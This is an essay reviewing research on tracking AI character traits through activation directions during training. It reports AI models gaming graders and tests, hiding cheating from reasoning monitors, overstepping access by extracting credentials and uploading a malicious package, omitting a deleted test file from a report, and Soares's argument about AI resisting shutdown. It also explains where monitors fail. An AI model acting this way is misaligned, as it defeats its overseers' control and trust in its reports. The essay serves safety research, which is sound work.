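| Training step | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Answers showing the trait | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

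A team that tests the model every 50 steps would find the trait in about 0%, 5% and 100% of answers at steps 0, 50 and 100. If the team treats any rate above 6% as dangerous, as Nghiem and colleagues did, the true rate is still acceptable at step 50 but crosses the limit about one step later. With 72 test answers, the model would pass at step 50 about three times in four. By the next test, at step 100, it would have been showing the trait in more than 95% of its answers for 30 steps.

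The projection readings at the same three tests would be 0, 5 and 10. Someone who knows the threshold is 6 can work out at step 50 that the model will reach it in ten more steps. Without knowing the threshold, they would have no reason to worry more about a reading of 5 than a reading of 3, because the readings would be the same if the threshold were 60 and the behaviour never appeared.

The number 3 in the formula affects how abrupt the change looks. If we replace it with k, the rate rises from 5% to 95% as the projection increases by about 5.9/k. For k = 3, that takes 20 steps. For k = 0.5, the rate would rise gradually over the whole run, from 4.7% to 88%.

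A team could also try to extrapolate from behaviour. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

log(P / (1 − P)) = 3(s − 6)

The log-odds of an answer showing the trait are −6 at step 40 and −3 at step 50. If they keep rising at that rate, they will reach 0, or even odds, at step 60. But only about one answer in 400 shows the trait at step 40, and only about one in 8,000 at step 30, so the team would need a very large test to measure these rates.

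### Three kinds of jump

When a graph of misalignment against training steps shows a jump, the jump may be in the metric, in the behaviour or in the model's internal state.

| What jumps | How to recognise it | What could have given warning |
|---|---|---|
| The metric only | The jump disappears when researchers rescore the same answers on a finer scale or ask more questions | A better behavioural test |
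| The behaviour, while the internal variable moves smoothly | The jump survives finer scoring, and the projection rises steadily through it | The projection, if the team knows the threshold |
| The internal variable | The projection itself jumps between closely spaced checkpoints | Some other internal measure that moves earlier |

A gradual change can also look like a jump if the measurements are too far apart. In Nghiem and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, for example, the drift may have risen smoothly before the first measurement.

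### Measured steering curves

In steering experiments, researchers set an internal variable themselves, so they can directly study how behaviour responds to it. The table shows the judge's scores, out of 100, for five traits in *PERSONA*.

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
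| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Carelessness rose by 81 points with the first unit of steering and by 12 with the second. Inventiveness rose more evenly, by 25 and 8 points, partly because it started at 63 and had less room to rise. Nervousness rose faster in the second unit than in the first. A monitor that used the same alarm level for every trait would therefore go off too late for some traits and too early for others.

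Three strengths are too few to show the shape of a curve. Carelessness might rise steadily between 0 and 1, or nearly all of the increase might happen between 0.4 and 0.5.

The effects of steering with the same vectors looked more regular on a personality questionnaire that the researchers had rewritten as scenarios and scored from 1 to 5. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and score was above 0.9. A correlation that high doesn't rule out a threshold. The three carelessness scores in the table have a correlation of 0.92 with steering strength, even though most of the increase comes within one unit of steering strength.

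Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured much finer curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of personas such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, which avoids the problem of needing thousands of samples to measure a small rate. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of examples in the prompt that answered as the persona would. The results closely fitted the formula

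log odds of the persona's answer = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

Here a is the effect of steering, b is the model's inclination without steering or examples, and γ and α describe how the effect of the examples builds up. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities measured at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit.

This result helps answer whether a projection follows a character's probability or its log odds, which the persona selection model leaves open. Each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the projection. In this experiment, it also added a fixed amount to the log odds, so the probability followed a threshold curve like the one in the worked example. If training works the same way, the projection would start to move well before the behaviour does.

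The relation held only over a limited range of strengths. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The questions also measured what the model would say about itself, which may differ from what it would do.

### Thresholds that move

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, examples in the prompt add to the effect of steering, so the threshold depends on the conversation. In the worked example, a prompt that added 3 to the log odds would lower the threshold from 6 to 5. The model at step 50 would then show the trait in half of its answers instead of 4.7%. A team that measures the threshold using short, neutral prompts could set its alarm too high for long conversations or jailbreaks.

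A team might also use the formula to estimate the threshold before training reaches it. They could steer each checkpoint further along the direction and record how much steering it takes to change the behaviour. Nadaf's persona subspace would be a natural candidate for this test, since adding it more strongly produced more misaligned answers. The estimate would be right only if further training moved the model in the same way as steering.

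*Belief Dynamics* predicted how many examples would tip the model into a persona, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual numbers. The predictions came from a curve first fitted to measurements of behaviour, so the method still needs calibration.

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated steering strength for seven traits in three models. They trained a small network to shift the activations toward a trait described in words, rather than adding a fixed vector. They measured the trait score at 13 strengths on ten questions, fitted a rising curve, and used it to choose the strength for a requested score. On ten new questions, the average scores were typically 5 to 6 points away from the requested ones. However, the curves covered only 22 of 28 requested scores in Llama 3.1 8B and 14 in Gemma 3 4B.

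The scores on new questions show how much the curves differ:

| Trait and model | Score at each strength |
|---|---|
| Impoliteness, Llama 3.1 8B | 9 at 0.43, 48 at 0.61, 62 at 0.94, 77 at 2.78 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-8B | 13 at 0.40, 37 at 1.11, 56 at 1.49, 80.5 at 2.20 |

In Llama, raising the strength by 0.18 added 39 points of impoliteness, while raising it by another 2.2 added only 28. In Qwen, sycophancy rose fairly evenly. Each model had its own controller, so the shapes of the increases can be compared between the two rows, but the strengths can't.

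When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. This shows that a modest update to the controller can make a calibration out of date. It isn't evidence that fine-tuning a language model moves its thresholds, because the language model stayed frozen. The failures Nghiem and colleagues report on models unlike those in their calibration data suggest that a monitor's calibration can also become out of date when the model changes.

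### When more steering means less of the trait

As steering strength increases, trait scores often rise and then fall, rather than levelling off as a threshold curve would. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that for most personas the trait score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the answers became steadily less coherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its mathematical model, steering toward a concept makes the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak at some strength and then fall.

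*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns in how one model responded to stronger steering. Steering for autonomy and deference had a growing effect until the model's behaviour suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user. Neither the length of the vector nor how well a probe could predict the trait indicated which pattern a trait would follow.

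Some of these effects probably occur because steering pushes activations to values they would never reach on their own. Training adjusts the rest of the network at the same time, so a trained model may stay coherent at a projection where a steered model becomes incoherent. Steering curves are therefore most useful for tracking at moderate strengths where the model still behaves normally.

### Jumps that come from the metric

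Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, studied reports that abilities such as arithmetic appear suddenly once models are large enough. They argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. If a correct answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, then the chance of a fully correct answer is about

accuracy ≈ p^L

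whereas the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer, these give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Multiple-choice scoring can be even more abrupt, because the answer to a two-option question switches from wrong to right when the probability of the correct option passes 50%. Small tests also hide gradual progress. If a model's true accuracy is 0.5%, it will probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test.

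Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they asked more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities had appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. The team also chose equally harsh metrics for image models and made them appear to gain abilities suddenly.

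Their work compares the abilities of models of different sizes, so it only suggests what might happen to a disposition during training. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists don't think it fully dispels the idea of emergence. A harsh metric can also measure the thing that matters. If a harmful plan needs all 20 of its steps to work, its chance of success is 12% when each step works 90% of the time and 82% when each works 99% of the time. The danger rises steeply, although a team that measured single steps could predict the rise.

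Measurements of emergent misalignment usually have a cut-off too, typically counting an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores at each checkpoint are spread around an average with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20. The misalignment rate would then go from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Most of the rise comes in the last three checkpoints, even though the average score falls at a constant rate.

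Whether this happens depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose instead that every answer scores either 10 or 90, and a share q of them score 10. The average score is then 90 − 80q and the misalignment rate is q, so both change at the same pace and the cut-off doesn't create a jump. Some evidence suggests real scores are closer to this pattern. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b toward evil, most scores must have been near 0 or 100. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that near the steering threshold most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. In such cases, the average can rise smoothly while individual answers change abruptly.

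A cut-off can still hide the earliest changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the toxic persona feature rose at a lower share of bad data than the misalignment score did. The grader's strict cut-off may explain this difference, since some answers may have become slightly worse without counting as misaligned.

OpenAI's researchers also found the feature more active in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its behaviour had therefore changed along with the internal measure, but the main test did not detect the change.

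### A reported transition in training

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) published the best-known report of a sudden internal change during emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models with rank-1 LoRA, whose update writes to a single direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, which would be a jump in the internal variable. The paper also reports that the transition was visible in both the trained weights and the models' misalignment.

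The same work describes a study by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. The gradient norm measures how strongly the training data push the weights to change, so its peak could serve as an early warning of a change in behaviour.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others went from safe to risky and back to safe. They used either a single rank-1 LoRA adapter (a small trained update to the model's weights) or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure behaviour, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted the coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment.

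They looked for sudden turns in the adapter's path. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, they computed

cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

This is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it goes back the way it came, so a spike means a sharp turn.

They found a spike around step 200 of the first phase of risky training, but it didn't match any change in the misalignment rate. In later phases, the cosine rose and fell in waves, with no isolated spike. The waves grew larger from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. If a turn in the weights signalled misalignment, the safe phases should have looked different from the risky ones.

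The failed replication also has weaknesses. The paper compares the spike in the single-adapter run with the misalignment rate in the many-adapter run. The gradient norm in the many-adapter run also rose briefly around step 200, which the researchers dismiss as spurious. Given Arnold and Lörch's finding, a real internal transition might not coincide with a change in behaviour. The study is good evidence that sharp turns in an adapter are an unreliable sign of misalignment, but weaker evidence that no internal transition took place.

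It also doesn't test the projection. The cosine shows when the adapter's vector changes direction, but not whether it is moving toward a trait. An adapter could move in a straight line toward a harmful direction without producing a spike.

### Instant realignment and answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, the model's behaviour at first appeared to change suddenly in both directions. Misalignment rose sharply when training on risky advice began, and 40 examples of safe advice then sharply reduced it. The model then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again, as if realignment had made it resistant.

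They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and further training on risky answers could misalign the model again. They don't establish why length had this effect, but the result means that an irrelevant feature of the training data can cause a sudden change in behaviour, even when neither the metric nor a threshold is responsible.

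Whether misalignment appeared also depended on the test. The models showed no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions.

### Does the path matter?

The apparent resistance to further risky training would have been an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions. Suppose a behaviour appears when a projection rises above 6 but disappears only when the projection falls below 3. If the projection rose from 4 to 7 and then returned to 4, a model that did not show the behaviour at first would show it afterwards.

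*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports both sharp changes and hysteresis in direct preference optimisation, though its experiments mainly measure reasoning rather than character. Pollanen trained Mistral 7B, LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B with 13 values of β, which controls the trade-off between fitting the preference data and staying close to the original model. Pollanen then compared each trained model's log probabilities for correct and incorrect answers to a few fixed questions. A positive margin between the two means the model favours the correct answer.

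The three models responded differently. In Mistral, the margin for logic was negative at most values of β and positive only in a narrow band around 0.01. In LLaMA, the logic margin stayed negative while the margins for sycophancy and output format changed. In Qwen, all the margins changed smoothly. If the way character responds to training varies as much between models, we could infer little about one model from evidence that character changes smoothly in another.

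The change in Mistral is less sharp than it sounds. The logic margin, an average over three questions, moved only from −0.23 to 0.16 as β rose from 0.006 to 0.008, and it was slightly negative again at 0.009. This is a transition only if zero is treated as a boundary, the kind of cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues warn about. Different random seeds could also give opposite signs at the same β. Each value of β also has its own training run, so the results don't show how any single model changed over time.

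To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral in two ways that ended at the same setting, with five random seeds each:

| Margin | 200 steps at β = 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen argues that the metric can't have produced these differences because both groups of models took the same test. That is right, but the second group also trained for twice as long. Comparing the second group with models trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the effect of the path from the effect of extra training. The result closest to character, resistance to false claims, is not statistically significant and comes from only two questions.

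A network's answers depend only on its current weights and the input, so hysteresis means that different training paths produced different weights. If two checkpoints had the same projection but behaved differently, the cause would have to be a difference in their weights that the projection doesn't capture. Pollanen's experiments don't measure projections, so whether trait directions have this problem remains open.

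### Warnings before reward hacking

Some of the best evidence about timing comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Reward hacking can develop gradually enough during reinforcement learning for researchers to measure what comes before it.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) first checked whether reinforcement learning changes the relevant directions. It extracted directions for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, from a model before training and from two trained versions, only one of which had been able to hack. The trained versions' directions all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. Researchers could therefore keep using the original directions throughout this kind of training, whereas the refusal direction rotates, which makes refusal harder to track.

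In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model trained on a flawed grader didn't start hacking steadily until about step 164. Its hacking rate then rose toward a ceiling of about 65%. Before the steady hacking began, the model for a time wrote solutions that satisfied the flawed grader but only partly met the real requirements. Scores on direct probes of three components of learning to exploit the grader rose one after another, all before hacking became frequent. The model's written reasoning revealed less than these probes did.

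The model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks also changed over the run. It reasoned that they were correct solutions 82% of the time at step 40 but only 14% by step 200, while acknowledgements that the output was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. These measures changed before or alongside the hacking rate, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' monitor gave an average lead of only 0.4 steps. But a team can't tell from a rising probe score alone when hacking will begin.

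*SimHack* (2026) predicts that moment from behaviour alone, without running the full training. Its median error across 33 training recipes was 11.3%, or about 19 steps for an onset at step 164. A model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict the onset, because the training recipe and chance also mattered. For example, giving the model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more attempts per problem made it start sooner.

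## What could change without these directions showing it?

A model's character could change in a trait that nobody measured, or only in situations that the test prompts don't cover. A new model might also differ from the previous one in ways that measuring each model separately doesn't reveal. The "sharp left turn" is an extreme case, because Soares expects alignment measurements to look reassuring until it happens.

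### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises well enough outside its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. As its abilities rapidly increased, the good behaviour it learned in training would not carry over. The AI wouldn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, just as humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

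The prediction depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons have a simple logical structure, like arithmetic. Soares calls this an "attractor well" that a capable enough system slides into. But these lessons are useful for almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls a system toward the goals its developers want. A system that pursues goals more competently would have more reason to drop trained habits such as accepting shutdown, because it can't achieve much once it is off.

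Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it worked by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Soares also imagines a lab that trains an AI to let operators remove it from games, to leave game worlds intact and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, and the lab concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities generalise, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

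*What is the "sharp left turn"?* later separated this argument's claim that capabilities will spread to many domains, possibly all at once, from its claim that existing alignment techniques will fail when they do. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* describes how the failure could happen gradually, as training passes through phases that have no clear boundaries but each bring new problems.

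### Replies to the argument

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the analogy with evolution. Most of what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and natural selection passes on only slight changes in inherited traits. Humans pulled ahead of other animals when culture let them keep and build on what earlier generations had learned. AI training already keeps what it learns in the weights, so Pope argues that it has no similar bottleneck to remove.

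*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to AI. That standard would rule out most arguments from history, since the mechanism is never exactly the same.

A commenter on Soares's post argued that even if accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals have a common logical structure, an AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it pursues goals coherently. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are equivalent even though making a useful amount of matter from energy would take far more energy than humans can produce. If so, people could use AI scientists to work on alignment before the danger arrives.

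Others argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI. People have far fewer chances to correct a system that learns by itself than one they supervise closely. The essay's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### What trait directions can add to the dispute

Both sides predict a smooth record so far, so seeing one is only weak evidence against a left turn. Suppose someone gives a left turn a 50% chance. If the probability of a smooth record so far is 90% on Soares's view and 95% on Barak's, seeing one lowers that chance only to about 49%.

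Soares accepts that this makes the theory hard to test, but says it might count against the theory if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a left turn. Each time a model gained a broad new ability, researchers could use trait directions to measure its dispositions in the new domain and compare them with its behaviour there. If good dispositions kept carrying over, the claim that they are shallow would become less plausible. But the readings couldn't show how a disposition will carry over to a domain that nobody has tested.

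Trait directions could also miss the failure that Soares describes, in which a trained habit survives but stronger considerations override it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, contains a mild example. A user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but it lacked the credentials, so it searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. As it went on, internal features for security risks and for persisting after failure became more active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. Monitoring only whether the model still recognised risk would not have revealed the problem.

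### Traits that nobody extracted

A fixed set of directions covers only the traits someone thought to include, and few people would have included calmness as a warning sign. Anthropic's researchers tested what made an earlier version of Mythos Preview take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They used persona vectors, sparse autoencoder features, and emotion vectors extracted from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less common. When steered toward calmness, the model spent less time deliberating before it acted.

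Monitoring more directions helps, but it also raises more false alarms. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. If a team applied that rule to 100 independent features, an ordinary transcript would trigger at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic therefore had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and had people review the most worrying ones. They found real problems, including a case in which a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria.

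Unsupervised methods can find features that nobody chose in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* did this with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. It picked out 100 features using prompts from tests of deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. But the researchers already had tests on which the model misbehaved, so they knew where to look.

Another approach is to train a model to describe activations in ordinary language. Anthropic used such a tool on a training run in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file and didn't mention it in its report. The descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model had written nothing about one. The sparse autoencoder showed no sign of this, perhaps because it was too small to learn the relevant feature. So a dictionary of features can be incomplete even if nobody chose the features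 by hand.

These descriptions can include invented details. A 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, recommends them as a source of hypotheses that need independent checks, and notes that they are expensive to produce. Developers still have to choose which activations to describe. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts. One description showed that the model represented a claim about test results as fabricated. That helps explain known misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that the method would have found it first.

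### Comparing successive generations

Barak's argument is about successive generations of AI, but separately pretrained models don't share coordinates, so a direction from one has no meaning in another. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes how a model can pass traits to another through training data that look like meaningless numbers, but only if both started from the same initial weights, which is a sign of how specific these internal details are.

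Researchers can extract the direction again in the new model, but then they also need a common scale. One way to get one is to place the model's usual activation h̄ between the averages for suppressing and expressing the trait:

z = (h̄ · d − m₋ · d) / (m₊ · d − m₋ · d)

A z of 0 means the model's usual activation matches its activation when suppressing the trait, and a z of 1 means it matches its activation when expressing the trait. Rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching the activation space leaves z unchanged.

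The endpoints can still move between models. Suppose the old model scores 0 when told not to be evil, 10 when told to be evil and 2 by default, so z, the default's position between the endpoints, is 0.20. The new model scores 0, 20 and 3, so z is 0.15. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the new model is less evil by default or just better at acting evil when told to.

Comparing a model with many characters would depend less on one pair of endpoints. Lu and colleagues found that characters were arranged similarly along the main component in three unrelated models, and Anthropic's summary of the research suggests this reflects something general about how language models organise characters. Researchers could therefore describe a new model by the characters it most resembles. This would work best for traits that vary strongly between characters, and might miss a disposition that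 no familiar character has.

For now, developers can compare generations more directly by behaviour. Anthropic had two other models investigate Mythos 5.1 in each of about 2,100 scenarios, did the same for earlier Claude models, and scored the results. Mythos 5.1 scored lower on overall misalignment than Mythos 5 but slightly higher than Opus 5. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, it did worse than every Claude model released since Mythos Preview. Character can therefore improve in one respect and get worse in another between releases, which a single overall trend would not show.

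The changes can also be large. Anthropic's 2026 alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes a simulated hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This was an improvement, but a drop of 50 percentage points between releases is hard to call gradual. Barak could reply that the underlying disposition changed less than the rate did, as might happen if the disposition was near a threshold.

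### Reinforcement learning

Most evidence about trait directions comes from supervised fine-tuning of fairly small open models. Leading models also go through long reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. The models produce their own training examples, so developers can't screen them all in advance.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained in the company's own environments, where they learned reward hacking, later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They gave the models programming problems with three loopholes. They described the loopholes to some models in the prompts, and trained others on roughly 70,000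 synthetic documents describing the loopholes before reinforcement learning.

All four models learned to cheat under most settings when given hints in the prompt, but only the two OLMo models did with the documents alone. The misbehaviour that followed was uneven, as the results for the document-trained models show.

| Model and random seed | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
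|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The 7B model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained without loopholes, so cheating may not explain all of its misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues suspect that three loopholes are few enough for a model to memorise, and that more varied ones would teach a general tendency to seek reward. If a model only memorised its cheats, its activations might barely shift along any trait direction.

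Golechha and colleagues ran the misalignment tests at every checkpoint of only one training run and reported no activation measurements, so we can't tell from their study whether this kind of misalignment usually begins gradually or abruptly, or whether a projection would give warning of it. The cheating sometimes developed unevenly. In one long run, OLMo 32B learned to cheat, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to cheat again more robustly. A team that measured behaviour during the collapse might have thought the problem was over.

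One of their findings strengthens the case for internal measurements. When training penalised the models for moving too far from their starting point, they still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Anyone monitoring only that reasoning could have missed the cheating. The comparison covers only a few runs.

### Internal measurements in leading models

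Little published evidence tracks a trait direction across checkpoints during a leading model's post-training. The Mythos Preview system card comes closest, comparing the pretrained and finished models on the same text. Activation along persona vectors related to rigour was higher in the finished model, while activation along emotion vectors was mostly unchanged. This fits the idea that post-training taught the model to deliberate before acting.

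Anthropic also had both versions continue transcripts from just before the finished model misbehaved. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions increased most over post-training, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts already contained the finished model's work, and it is unclear what a pretrained model would naturally do in that setting.

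The researchers mostly failed to explain these changes by shifts in activations. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and features with stronger effects hadn't clearly shifted more. In some cases, the researchers instead traced a behaviour to training data that had directly rewarded something very similar.

This is a problem for any monitor that reads only position. In a simple case, a direction's contribution to behaviour is its projection s multiplied by a sensitivity β. The change between two checkpoints is then

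β₁s₁ − β₀s₀ = β₁(s₁ − s₀) + (β₁ − β₀)s₀

The monitor measures only the change in s. If s stays at 2 while β rises from 1 to 3, the contribution triples but the monitor's reading stays the same. Researchers can check for this by repeating the steering tests at each checkpoint, which measures β directly. *From Rebound to Remedy* found that directions related to reward hacking hardly rotated during reinforcement learning, but a direction can stay stable while its effect changes.

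Amplifying a feature can also reduce the behaviour it represents. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made Mythos Preview stop looking for credentials and refuse the task. Suppressing the feature also stopped the search, because the model then didn't consider the risky approach. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more likely, and stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. If so, a high reading could mean that the model is about to misbehave or about to refuse.

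Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model's internal awareness of being graded grew during training and was lower in deployment. This awareness differs from a trait such as honesty, but it matters for measuring traits because a model may behave differently when it represents its situation as a test.

### When the same disposition has a new trigger

A model can also become more dangerous because it more often encounters, or thinks it encounters, a situation that triggers harmful behavior. Suppose a model acts recklessly in 80% of the tasks where it thinks its environment is simulated, and never otherwise. If training raises the share of tasks where it thinks this from 5% to 50%, its overall rate of reckless actions rises from 4% to 40%. Yet on a fixed set of prompts that the model interprets as it did before training, the projection of its activations onto a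 recklessness direction could stay the same.

One of the incidents Anthropic investigated resembles this example. Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

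Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise real systems, but the context had biased its judgement.

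Changing what the model said about reality didn't necessarily change what it did. At one point before the upload, adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. When a message clearly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued along the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A direction for "thinks this is a simulation" therefore wouldn't have fully predicted its behaviour either.

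Recent context also mattered. Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how long before the harmful action it did so:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

The weights were the same in every case, but the model would have been much more obedient in a short test soon after an instruction than hours into a task.

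Tracking biased reasoning over training might not have helped either, because the examples Anthropic found in reinforcement learning transcripts didn't become more common as training continued. Anthropic also had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests, because none had combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. After the misbehaviour, interpretability tools provided only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

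The obvious remedy is to take readings during real work as well as on fixed prompts, and to run behavioural tests in more varied situations. Tests alone can mislead because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it was aware of being evaluated, compared with about 0.3% in internal coding sessions. When researchers suppressed the directions for this awareness, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Internal readings can therefore help show when a behavioural test understates misbehaviour.

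Developers can then add each new failure to their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. The company says this supports gradual deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI's approach can work as long as each new failure is small enough to recover from, but Soares argues that eventually one will be too large.
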